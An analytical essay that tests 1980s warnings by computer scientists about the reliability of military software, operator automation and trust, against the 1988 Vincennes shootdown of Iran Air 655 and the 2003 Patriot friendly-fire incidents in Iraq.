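# The Vincennes shootdown and the Patriot friendly-fire incidents as tests of 1980s warnings about military computers

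## What computer professionals warned of in the 1980s

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled airliner, over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, and the pilot of a third aircraft fired on a Patriot radar. Both the Vincennes and Patriot crews relied mainly on a computer to know what was in the sky. It gathered radar data, helped to tell friend from enemy and directed the missiles. Some computer scientists had argued for several years before 1988 that people could not rely on weapon computers of this general kind, and critics later cited both sets of accidents as proof. But the warnings were mostly about something other than accidents like these, which affects how well the accidents support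 them.

### Aegis, Patriot and their vocabulary

Aegis is the US Navy's radar, computer and missile system for tracking and engaging many air targets at once. Its radar searches the whole sky around the ship, and its computers combine the radar returns with reports from other ships and aircraft. The crew see the result on screens in the combat information centre, a closed room inside the hull. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based counterpart. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van with a small crew and several launchers, and it defends against aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. The crew must work quickly because these missiles arrive within minutes of launch.

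Both crews look at tracks rather than at the aircraft themselves. A track is the computer's record of one radar contact, with a number, position, course, speed, altitude and a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown. A track can misrepresent the aircraft. Two sensors can produce two tracks for a single aircraft, and a label may come from a rule that does not fit the case.

Part of the label comes from IFF, or identification friend or foe. A radio transmitter sends a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder sends back a coded reply. IFF has several modes. Civil airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft also use, while Mode IV is encrypted and only friendly military aircraft can reply to it correctly. A correct Mode IV reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an airliner or a friendly fighter with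 a faulty transponder would also fail to reply.

Patriot's crew can also choose how much to leave to the computer. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if a person authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The computer detects, classifies and ranks the targets in both modes, so even an operator who must authorise each shot is judging a classification the computer has already made.

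### The authors and what they were writing about

The American argument about weapon software grew out of a March 1983 speech in which President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon then set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight, which the press called Star Wars. David Parnas, an expert on its computing panel, had helped to develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 fighter-bomber (The New York Times, 1985). He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter. In these essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why nobody could build trustworthy software for SDI and stressed that he did not object to weapons development in general.

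On the day he resigned, a symposium on unintentional nuclear war opened in Budapest. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for that meeting, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) asked what it would mean to prove a weapon program correct. Two years later, in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Alan Borning (1987) examined the missile-warning and command systems that the United States and the Soviet Union were already using.

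Smith belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an organisation in Palo Alto, California, and Borning thanked several of its members, as well as Parnas, for their help. Smith, Borning and Parnas knew one another's arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be. CPSR also produced its own assessment of the Strategic Computing Initiative, by Severo Ornstein, Smith and Lucy Suchman. The journal Cybernetic printed it in 1985. The initiative was a five-year, $600 million programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to develop a robot vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage battles. DARPA's director published a reply to the assessment.

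Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew the material for *Ironies of Automation* (1983) from chemical and power plants and from airliner cockpits. The paper does not discuss weapons.

Hardly any of these warnings concerned a ship or a battery firing at an aircraft. Parnas wrote about a defense against nuclear attack, and Smith and Borning wrote mainly about false alarms that might start a nuclear war. The Strategic Computing Initiative was closer to the battlefield. Borning also briefly mentioned Korean Air Lines Flight 007, the civil airliner that Soviet forces shot down in 1983, and took the incident as a sign that the Soviet command system had problems. Applying the warnings to Aegis and Patriot extends them, and each step of that extension needs its own justification.

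None of these writers sorted their worries into kinds. This report divides them into a testing warning, an automation warning and a trust warning because one accident can support one of the three and count against another.

### The testing warning

Computer professionals warned in the 1980s that nobody could test weapon software under the conditions of real use, so real use would expose its faults. They argued this openly and at length.

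Parnas started from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe a bridge or an amplifier well enough, so a small change in the input gives a small change in the output, and an engineer who keeps the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises. Early digital devices were not continuous, but they had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has a great many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has vastly more states than the non-repeating parts of the hardware, has little repeated structure, and can follow an entirely different path when one input changes.

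According to Parnas, programmers get software to work by trial and error. They write something, find that it fails, fix it, and repeat until the rate of new errors falls to a level that managers will accept. Military programs go through the same process. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to change code, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. Parnas thought that software became reliable only through such changes in the field.

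That approach was impossible for SDI, because no one could stage a realistic nuclear attack as a rehearsal, and a real one would be over before anybody could correct a fault. Fire-control software also has to rely on assumptions about what enemy weapons look like and how they move in order to recognise targets. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if the enemy could change those characteristics on the day of battle.

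Smith reached a similar conclusion from an actual failure. On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported it as a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. No part had broken and, on Smith's reading, the program had worked as designed. Its designers had built it on a model of the world, a simplified description of what could appear in the sky, that left out the moon.

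Smith therefore distinguished between a program that fails to match its model and a model that fails to match the world. What computer scientists called proofs of correctness deal only with the first kind of failure. They compare a program with a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do, and people write both in terms of the same model. In Smith's toy example, someone specifies a program that takes a number and finds two others whose product is that number, then proves that the program meets the specification. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the author forgot to rule out that answer. Simulation has the same limitation because the people who write the simulated battle use the same model as those who wrote the program, so only use in the real setting tests the model against the world.

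Borning argued that testers test for the circumstances they expect, and that the worst trouble comes from circumstances they did not expect. Routine operation soon reveals some of these, as it did with the moon. But a warning system also has to work in a crisis, and no government would create a series of grave crises to test it.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, objected to Parnas and CPSR in *Computing for SDI*, signed JMC (1985), that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The dispute continued that summer in the RISKS Forum (1985), an electronic digest on the dangers of computers, where he and Parnas both wrote about SDI. McCarthy's objection is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible in principle. Parnas replied that, in practice, the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, while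 official estimates for SDI ran to as many as ten million. I think Smith's argument is more damaging because it would hold even if McCarthy were right. A fully verified program at Thule would still have reported the moon as an attack.

The warning applies less well to Aegis and Patriot than to SDI, because they belong to the class of weapons that Parnas considered testable. Crews can fire at target drones, exercise against friendly aircraft and report faults to the manufacturer between engagements. Parnas gave a milder warning about this class, saying that bugs still turn up in battle after thorough flight tests and that the military software in everyday use "is not likely to be correct".

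An accident would support the testing warning only if it involved a fault in the software or the model behind it, and if the fault appeared under conditions that earlier trials had not reproduced and could not easily have reproduced. An airspace crowded with friendly, hostile and civil aircraft in the middle of a war might qualify. The accident would count against the warning if the equipment had worked as designed and shown its crew accurate data. It would also count against the warning if trials had already revealed the fault and the service had fielded the weapon anyway, because testing would then have worked. If realistic trials were possible but nobody held them, the accident would support the advice to test under real conditions, but not the claim that such testing cannot be done.

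### The automation warning

The automation warning is the claim that fast, complex weapon computers leave the people nominally in charge too little time and understanding to correct them. Different authors raised the problems of time and understanding.

All three papers on nuclear weapons explicitly warned that time would be short. Parnas listed this among the features of SDI, which would be in action so briefly that people would have little chance to intervene. Borning wrote that the defence would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch to hit missiles while their engines were still burning. He saw the same pressure in ordinary command centres, where designers were starting to have computers merge reports from many sensors into a single picture. With more data and tighter deadlines, people have less time to check that picture, and the computer will typically give no sign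 that it has been given more than it can handle.

Borning contrasted this with a case in which people did have time. Early on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two missiles approaching from submarines, and eighteen seconds later they showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The senior duty officers of three command posts conferred and doubted the warning because the centre that processed the sensor data had no sign of an attack, the posts were receiving different information, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern. They called off the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. A failed chip had been putting random digits into the field for the number of missiles detected. Borning concluded that human judgement had been essential and that the procedures had left enough time for it. He feared that newer weapons and policies would take that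 time away.

Bainbridge explained why an operator may not understand a situation well enough to take over from a machine. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Both tasks are harder than the work that was automated. Skills fade without use, so the operator is out of practice when something unusual happens. Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build up, so an operator who must act at once has little information to act on. The manual operators she described came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant.

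Her more fundamental argument was that monitoring the computer is "an impossible task" for a person. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks broadly acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the task to begin with, it is unclear what that check is worth. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

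Smith thought people should be uneasy about a machine having a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe, and just as uneasy, for much the same reasons, about a person having the same few seconds. His worry was the haste, and he suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. If haste is the problem, a defender of Aegis or Patriot can fairly reply that an approaching aircraft limits the time to decide, and that a good computer may leave the crew more of that time than older instruments would.

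To support the automation warning, the record therefore has to show more than a short interval before firing. It has to show that information which would have stopped the shot was in the system or within reach, and that the crew could not find, check or understand it in the time the machine's operation left them. If operators did not know what rule had produced a label on their screen, that would be good evidence for the part of the warning about understanding. The warning would be weakened if the crew had time to spare, or if they understood the display and fired for other reasons. It would also be weakened if the deadline came entirely from the tactical situation and a crew with simpler equipment would have faced the same one and done no better.

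### The trust warning

The trust warning is the claim that operators will act on what the computer shows them even when other evidence contradicts it. None of these four authors stated it in that form, though people often call it the classic warning of the period, so it has to be pieced together from passing remarks.

Borning came closest to anticipating the later shootdowns. In a period of great tension or conventional war, he wrote, the officers who monitor the warning systems "would be less ready to dismiss a warning" as a computer error. In a crisis, people trust the computer more because its alarm fits what they already fear. He also retold an episode of November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders received four reports in one night that together looked like the start of a war: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over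 Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. People had fitted unrelated events into a pattern they were expecting. No computer misled them, so this was a different mistake from believing a machine, though the two can look alike from the outside.

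Bainbridge argued that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, as it might in peacetime. She based this partly on laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Her claim is about attention, so it does not cover operators who weigh the computer's output against other evidence and prefer it.

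Some of the evidence in these papers counts against the trust warning. Bainbridge quoted H. W. Sinaiko's 1972 observation that operators were willing to leave most decisions about assigning tasks to the computer when the load was light, but overrode it much more often when the load was heavy. If that held in combat, operators' trust should fall under pressure, contrary to the warning. The officers in the false alerts Borning described also doubted their screens. In 1960 they did not believe a display that gave the attack a certainty of 99.9 percent, partly, as Smith noted, because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. These alerts came in periods that were calm by Cold War standards, so they do not refute Borning's conditional claim, but they do show that people do not automatically defer to a computer, even when the stakes are very high.

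This makes the trust warning the hardest of the three to confirm. The computer must have shown something false or recommended something wrong, and the operator must have followed it despite having evidence to the contrary. If no such evidence was available, following the computer was reasonable, however badly it ended. If the display was right but the crew misread it or acted on what a colleague called out, they trusted the computer too little. Automatic mode raises a separate difficulty because the missile can launch without the operator's approval. An operator who failed to stop it may have trusted the computer, or may only have run out of time, in which case the accident belongs under the automation warning.

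## What happened in the three Patriot incidents

The three Patriot incidents fell within eleven days. Patriot's job in the invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that it had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. A crew that recognised an aircraft therefore had no reason to shoot at it, but in both shootdowns the screen showed a missile.

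### The Tornado, 23 March

The RAF Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March and killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. It was still 22 March by Greenwich time, so some official documents give that date. An RAF board of inquiry studied the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published the board's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

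The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had written very broad criteria to cover the many types of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, and the Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent towards the base. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. This resembles the failure Smith described at Thule, where the program followed its rules, but the rules covered a case their writers had not intended.

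The battery interrogated the track and received no IFF reply. The board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. It found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, that might not have shown in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft had logged no fault either. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any interrogation during the mission.

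Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, might still have identified the aircraft as friendly. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because its contact with battalion headquarters was so poor. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a crew with that picture would more likely have recognised the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

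The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. They could also have overridden the label by hand, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. But a crew who believed the label had a strong reason not to wait, since a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. The US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the specific Iraqi ones or on how to spot a false alarm.

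The Ministry of Defence did not state whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode. It did write that the crew had time to decide and that they launched the missile, which suggests that they chose to fire because of a wrong label. The Tornado shootdown therefore supports the warning about trust better than a launch that nobody had approved would. The support is limited, though, because the crew had little other evidence to check the label against.

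US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF, the routing of aircraft and control of the airspace, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

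Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had long criticised Patriot's record, doubted parts of this account. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he inferred from the British summary that the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the only evidence of what the operators saw and did is their own statements. Postol also did not accept that the Tornado's Mode IV had failed, but there is no firm sign that the aircraft replied to anyone that night, which weakens his case on that point.

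Postol's other objection is harder to answer. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at more than 2,000 feet per second. One minute from the battery, a HARM would be roughly 25 to 30 miles away. The Tornado could have been flying at little more than 800 feet per second, so at the same point it would be only about 10 to 15 miles away. On these figures, the computer classified the Tornado as a supersonic missile although it was flying at less than half a HARM's speed. The broad criteria may explain this, but the Ministry of Defence did not publish the speeds they allowed. Postol also assumed that the crew fired at once, which the ministry did not claim.

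### The F-16, 24 March

In the next incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired at a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf, Iraq. Accounts disagree about the date. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* carried a Central Command spokesman's statement, made on a Tuesday, that placed the attack on the previous day, 24 March. An Agence France-Presse report in Dawn, *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), also gave that date. The Register placed it two days after the Tornado shootdown, which it dated to 23 March, giving 25 March. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an NBC News story, also put it two days after the Tornado shootdown but dated the shootdown to 22 March, giving 24 March. The two dates for the Tornado shootdown probably caused the confusion, and 24 March is the better supported date for the F-16 attack.

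Accounts of the damage also vary. The Central Command spokesman said the F-16's anti-radiation missile damaged the radar, while the unnamed official quoted by Agence France-Presse said it knocked the radar out. The Washington Post, as quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003), reported that the missile destroyed the radar dish. The strike may well have put the radar out of action, but it is unclear whether the Army could repair it. Nobody was hurt, and the unnamed official explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

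StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) added, without citing a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter travelling with a Patriot unit, witnessed the strike and remembered a white flash that everybody there took for an Iraqi mortar attack. The mortar story may have come from that mistake.

Most reports agree that the Patriot radar had locked on to the F-16. It is not known how the computer had labelled the aircraft or how close the battery came to firing. The Washington Post reported that the battery was preparing to fire, but a radar lock does not establish that. Patriот radars locked on to aircraft elsewhere too. The National Interest's *Fact* quoted the writer Lambeth on crews who had to drop chaff, manoeuvre hard and call the airborne radar controllers to break a Patriot's lock. Philip Coyle,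 the Pentagon's former director of operational testing, told the Los Angeles Times that the F-16 pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have thought it was Iraqi.

The only mistake that the public evidence establishes is therefore that the pilot mistook a friendly radar for an enemy one. The incident shows that American aircraft and Patriot batteries were a danger to each other, but it is weak evidence about how Patriot operators used their computer.

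### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot engaged anything. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, was brought in by the Army to study the shootdowns and described the commanders' solution in *Patriot Wars* (2017). They had the batteries put their launchers on standby, where they could not fire, but left the computer in automatic mode. It would keep choosing targets, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

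The computer was in automatic mode and a hostile track was already on the screen, so only the launcher's status was preventing the missile from firing. An order to make the launcher ready therefore had the same effect as an order to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18Cs were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the Information Coordination Center, the command post that directed the battalion's batteries. The command post then marked the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected what it took for a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was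 protecting.

Each report made the others more believable. Central Command found that the operators at all three places became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing one real missile. But the reports were less independent than they must have seemed. Both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a shared fault could have produced the same error twice.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gave more detail from unnamed Army sources. He identified the second battery as Echo Battery, which he had accompanied earlier in the war. By his account, its screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself, and the track did not look like any false track the crew had seen before. His details need some caution because he wrote in one place that the Tornado had appeared on Patriot's screen as a cruise missile and in another as a ballistic missile. The Ministry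 of Defence identified the symbol as that of an anti-radiation missile.

The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley wrote that the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could, and two interceptors were launched. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

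According to the Washington Post's paraphrase, the command centre ordered a launch. The wording that NBC News Clone reproduced from Central Command's summary is closer to Hawley's account. In that version, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", the missiles were launched, and the staff had broken the procedures for obtaining that status. Central Command did not specify which procedures. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement once the missiles were in flight.

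According to Riggs, an operator could press a tab to see more data on a track, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. That data might have prevented the shot, but the missiles launched before anybody at Echo could check it. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen had changed the label on the pilot's wingman from unknown to ballistic missile. That crew had more time because they were further back, and they checked the data and held their fire despite orders to launch. If Riggs's sources were right, this is the best evidence in the three incidents for the automation warning, because two crews with the same equipment faced similar false labels and the one with more time avoided the mistake. However, Echo lacked time both because the predicted impact was seconds away and because the automatic launch took away whatever time remained.

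According to Hawley, the interceptor that hit the F/A-18 was launched at a false track, for a ballistic missile that did not exist. The interceptor was a PAC-3, the newest Patriot missile, which destroys its target by striking it directly instead of exploding nearby. A PAC-3 first flies towards the position that the ground system has predicted. As it gets close, it switches on its own seeker, a small radar in the nose, and steers towards what the seeker detects. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and detected the F/A-18, which happened to be there.

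The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, reported two white flashes in his night-vision equipment as the missiles launched. He tried to evade them, but they reached him in less than ten seconds and killed him. The screens in Echo's control van showed that the crew had destroyed a ballistic missile, and Riggs's sources described the crew as euphoric. The hit on White's aircraft had made the false track look genuine. Hawley doubted that the crew who launched ever knew for certain that they had fired on an F/A-18.

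### Where the false tracks came from

Central Command, and later the Defense Science Board, said the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile. Hawley instead wrote that the missile track was false from the start and that investigators later traced it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. In his account, the track did not correspond to any object, and the F/A-18 was merely nearby.

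Patriot crews had been seeing both kinds of error since before the invasion. At Camp Virginia in Kuwait, Riggs watched soldiers track what their screens showed as an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in and shouted not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. More often, he wrote, the screens showed missiles where there was nothing. Commanders and soldiers told him they had never seen these ghost missiles before operating in Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them for practice. An internal Army document recorded the same problem at a battery in Jordan before the invasion and noted that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

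Postol suggested that the false tracks came from Patriot radars working close together, but he called this an informed guess. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If it processes a neighbouring radar's pulse as its own echo, the measured time is meaningless, and the computer may place an object where there is none. Several such errors in a row could look like something moving at the speed of a missile.

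Postol's explanation is compatible with Hawley's. Both men attributed the false tracks to radar signals, not to the crew or an aircraft's transponder. Hawley presented interference as an established finding but did not name its source, which could have been any strong transmitter. Postol named a specific source, though he did not claim to have proved it. In the spring of 2003 he had suggested to the Los Angeles Times that Patriot was misinterpreting IFF signals, so his view had evidently changed.

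Some of what Riggs saw fits Postol's guess. The soldiers had trained at home and first saw the ghost missiles after joining a large force of Patriot batteries in Kuwait. A fault that needs several radars in range of one another would be hard to reproduce in training on one set of equipment. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, likewise thought the computer became confused because every radar was reporting a separate track. None of this is decisive, since Kuwait differed from a training range in many other ways.

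If the wingman's aircraft also turned into a missile on a Patriot screen that night, it is harder to believe Hawley's version, in which the F/A-18s only happened to be near a stray false track. The explanation might be that a pulse from one Patriot radar bounced off an aircraft and reached another radar, so that a real aircraft helped create a false track. Recordings of the radar data might have settled the matter, but Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

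The Tornado's label came from a real aircraft that met criteria that were too broad. Neither of those explanations is needed for it, so the two shootdowns probably had different technical faults.

According to Riggs, Echo Battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once on the day after White's death. The battery had lost contact with its command post and had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. Riggs's sources believed the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft.

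### The Defense Science Board's list of shortfalls

A Defense Science Board task force studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but the board published a summary in January 2005. The task force judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It wrote that the friendly-fire incidents generally involved a complex chain of failures, and that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". It identified three shortfalls but did not claim to have reconstructed each accident.

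One shortfall was in identification friend or foe (IFF). Mode IV had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Even a very rare failure mattered because there were so many aircraft and batteries that millions of encounters between them were possible. The Tornado shootdown is a plain example of this shortfall, but the F/A-18 shootdown is not, since neither Hawley nor the published parts of Central Command's findings traced the false missile to a transponder.

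Another problem was the lack of a shared air picture. The task force found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft lacked the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design needed to share information. People tend to assume that these systems exchange data and agree on which track is which. A Patriot battery could be isolated, as the one that shot down the Tornado was. In the F/A-18 case, however, the two batteries and their command post were in contact, which spread a false report and made it more convincing. Better links would have helped only if they had brought in a different kind of evidence, such as the Navy's knowledge of where its own aircraft were.

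The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy, along with its procedures, displays and software. The Army ran the system largely on automatic and trained operators to trust it, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, a handful of enemy missiles flew among tens of thousands of friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions and expected this to require new software, displays and training. This shortfall applies to both shootdowns, but it is the broadest of the three and does not distinguish a crew's misplaced trust in the system from a display that gave them little reason to doubt it.

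### Who could authorise a shot afterwards

Riggs wrote that early in the invasion, the battalion he accompanied could launch without approval from any higher command, and that he saw no change in that rule despite the false tracks. The first restriction Hawley described was the standby order after the Tornado shootdown. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional review of Patriot's record in 1991, told the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting at aircraft.

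After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controlling authority specifically approved the shot. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anybody to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the rule was not tested during the war.

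In December 2004 the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed the remedies the Army had begun to introduce. They included satellite radio to connect battalion command posts with the headquarters that identifies targets and authorises engagements, and software to classify aircraft and missiles better and to match tracks from different sensors. Despite these changes, the Air Force kept control, and it still held the authority for every Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

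## The critics' case that the warnings came true

Within days of the loss of Iran Air 655, critics claimed it had proved them right. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, and climbed towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers III took it for an F-14 fighter and ordered his crew to fire two missiles. Four days later, on 7 July 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* said the shootdown fulfilled critics' worst fears about costly weapons of doubtful capability. Tom Amlie, an Air Force analyst, told the newspaper it was "just one more bit of proof that it doesn't work".

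Amlie was talking about combat beyond visual range, in which crews fire at aircraft they cannot see. The critics in the article, who were defence analysts and a congressman, argued that because IFF cannot tell a neutral aircraft from a hostile one, a crew firing at long range cannot be sure what it will hit. Congressman Denny Smith, who had flown in Vietnam, expected the Air Force to go back to checking targets by eye the first time it shot down its own men. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also thought American forces would certainly shoot down their own aircraft in a major European war. He supported the weapons anyway, because he thought it wrong to send young people to war with simpler ones.

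These forecasts match the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 more closely than the 1980s papers on nuclear weapons do. But they depend very little on computers, since an aircraft beyond the horizon is hard to identify with any equipment. A supporter of the weapons also made the same forecast as the critics, so its accuracy does not show that the critics were right to oppose the weapons.

### What computer scientists argued in July 1988

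Computer scientists discussed the shootdown in the RISKS Forum, where Parnas and McCarthy had argued about SDI three years earlier. The *RISKS-FORUM Digest* (1988) of 8 July opened with a reply by Gary Chapman, executive director of CPSR, to readers who wanted to keep politics out of the discussion. Chapman wrote that the reliability of a ship's radar matters so much because the ship is in a combat zone. He argued that engineers should therefore question the wisdom of sending a system there, much as a match manufacturer would warn people not to use matches near gasoline.

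Chapman also wrote of a "social risk", meaning that a technology can help create the political conditions that make it dangerous. His example was the bombing of Vietnam, which the US Air Force kept recommending although it knew it was not weakening resistance. He did not claim that Aegis had malfunctioned or that CPSR had foreseen the accident. Because his argument did not depend on what caused the accident, no finding about the cause could have refuted it, and the accident could do little to confirm it.

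Parnas wrote in the same issue to correct the San Francisco Chronicle, which he said had misquoted him. He had told its reporter that it was ludicrous for people who could not tell an American F-14 from a French Airbus to claim they could write trustworthy software for SDI, which would have to tell Soviet warheads from decoys designed to look like them. SDI's task would be harder, since nobody had disguised the airliner. Parnas did not claim that the shootdown exposed a fault in Aegis. He thought there was far too little information to judge that, and he pointed out that the Aegis missile-defence software might not even have been involved.

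Parnas did suggest that the crew might have erred by seeing the warning "threat" and assuming that the computer knew it was tracking a military aircraft. In his view, nobody should expect a system designed mainly against low, fast missiles to distinguish between kinds of aircraft. This comes close to the warning about trust in computers, but Parnas stated it only as a possibility and attributed the error to the crew.

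Clifford Johnson, another contributor, came closer to the automation warning. He wondered whether Rogers's order was a decision or a "computer-prompted reflex", and asked what odds of being right even the best computer could give a commander in so short a time. He suggested that the odds might never be good enough to justify firing. Johnson admitted that nobody yet knew what information Rogers had used. Peter Neumann, who moderated the digest, remarked that interest was high despite, or perhaps because of, the lack of hard facts.

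The clearest claim that Rogers had trusted a faulty machine came from unnamed military officials, who told The Washington Post that Aegis had wrongly identified the aircraft as hostile and recommended the wrong action, and that Rogers had "believed the machines". The article, which Neumann excerpted in RISKS Digest on 11 July, raised the possibility that the people on board were the first known victims of artificial intelligence. Officers with combat experience said a captain had reason to doubt such a recommendation because the approaching aircraft had not directed its radar at the ship, had identified itself at least once as an airliner, and was unlikely to attack a heavily armed cruiser alone. On this account, the case fits the warning about trust exactly, because the captain followed a false answer from the computer despite other evidence.

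Herb Lin, who moderated a separate digest on arms issues, replied in the same issue that the whole debate was misdirected. He said the military had known for twenty years that identification was very hard, so a force that sent weapons into a crowded area would sooner or later hit an innocent target. He expected something else to go wrong the next time, and he wanted people to ask why the Navy was in the Gulf at all. Lin's prediction fits both the Vincennes and Patriot incidents, but it would fit almost any mistaken shootdown, with or without a computer.

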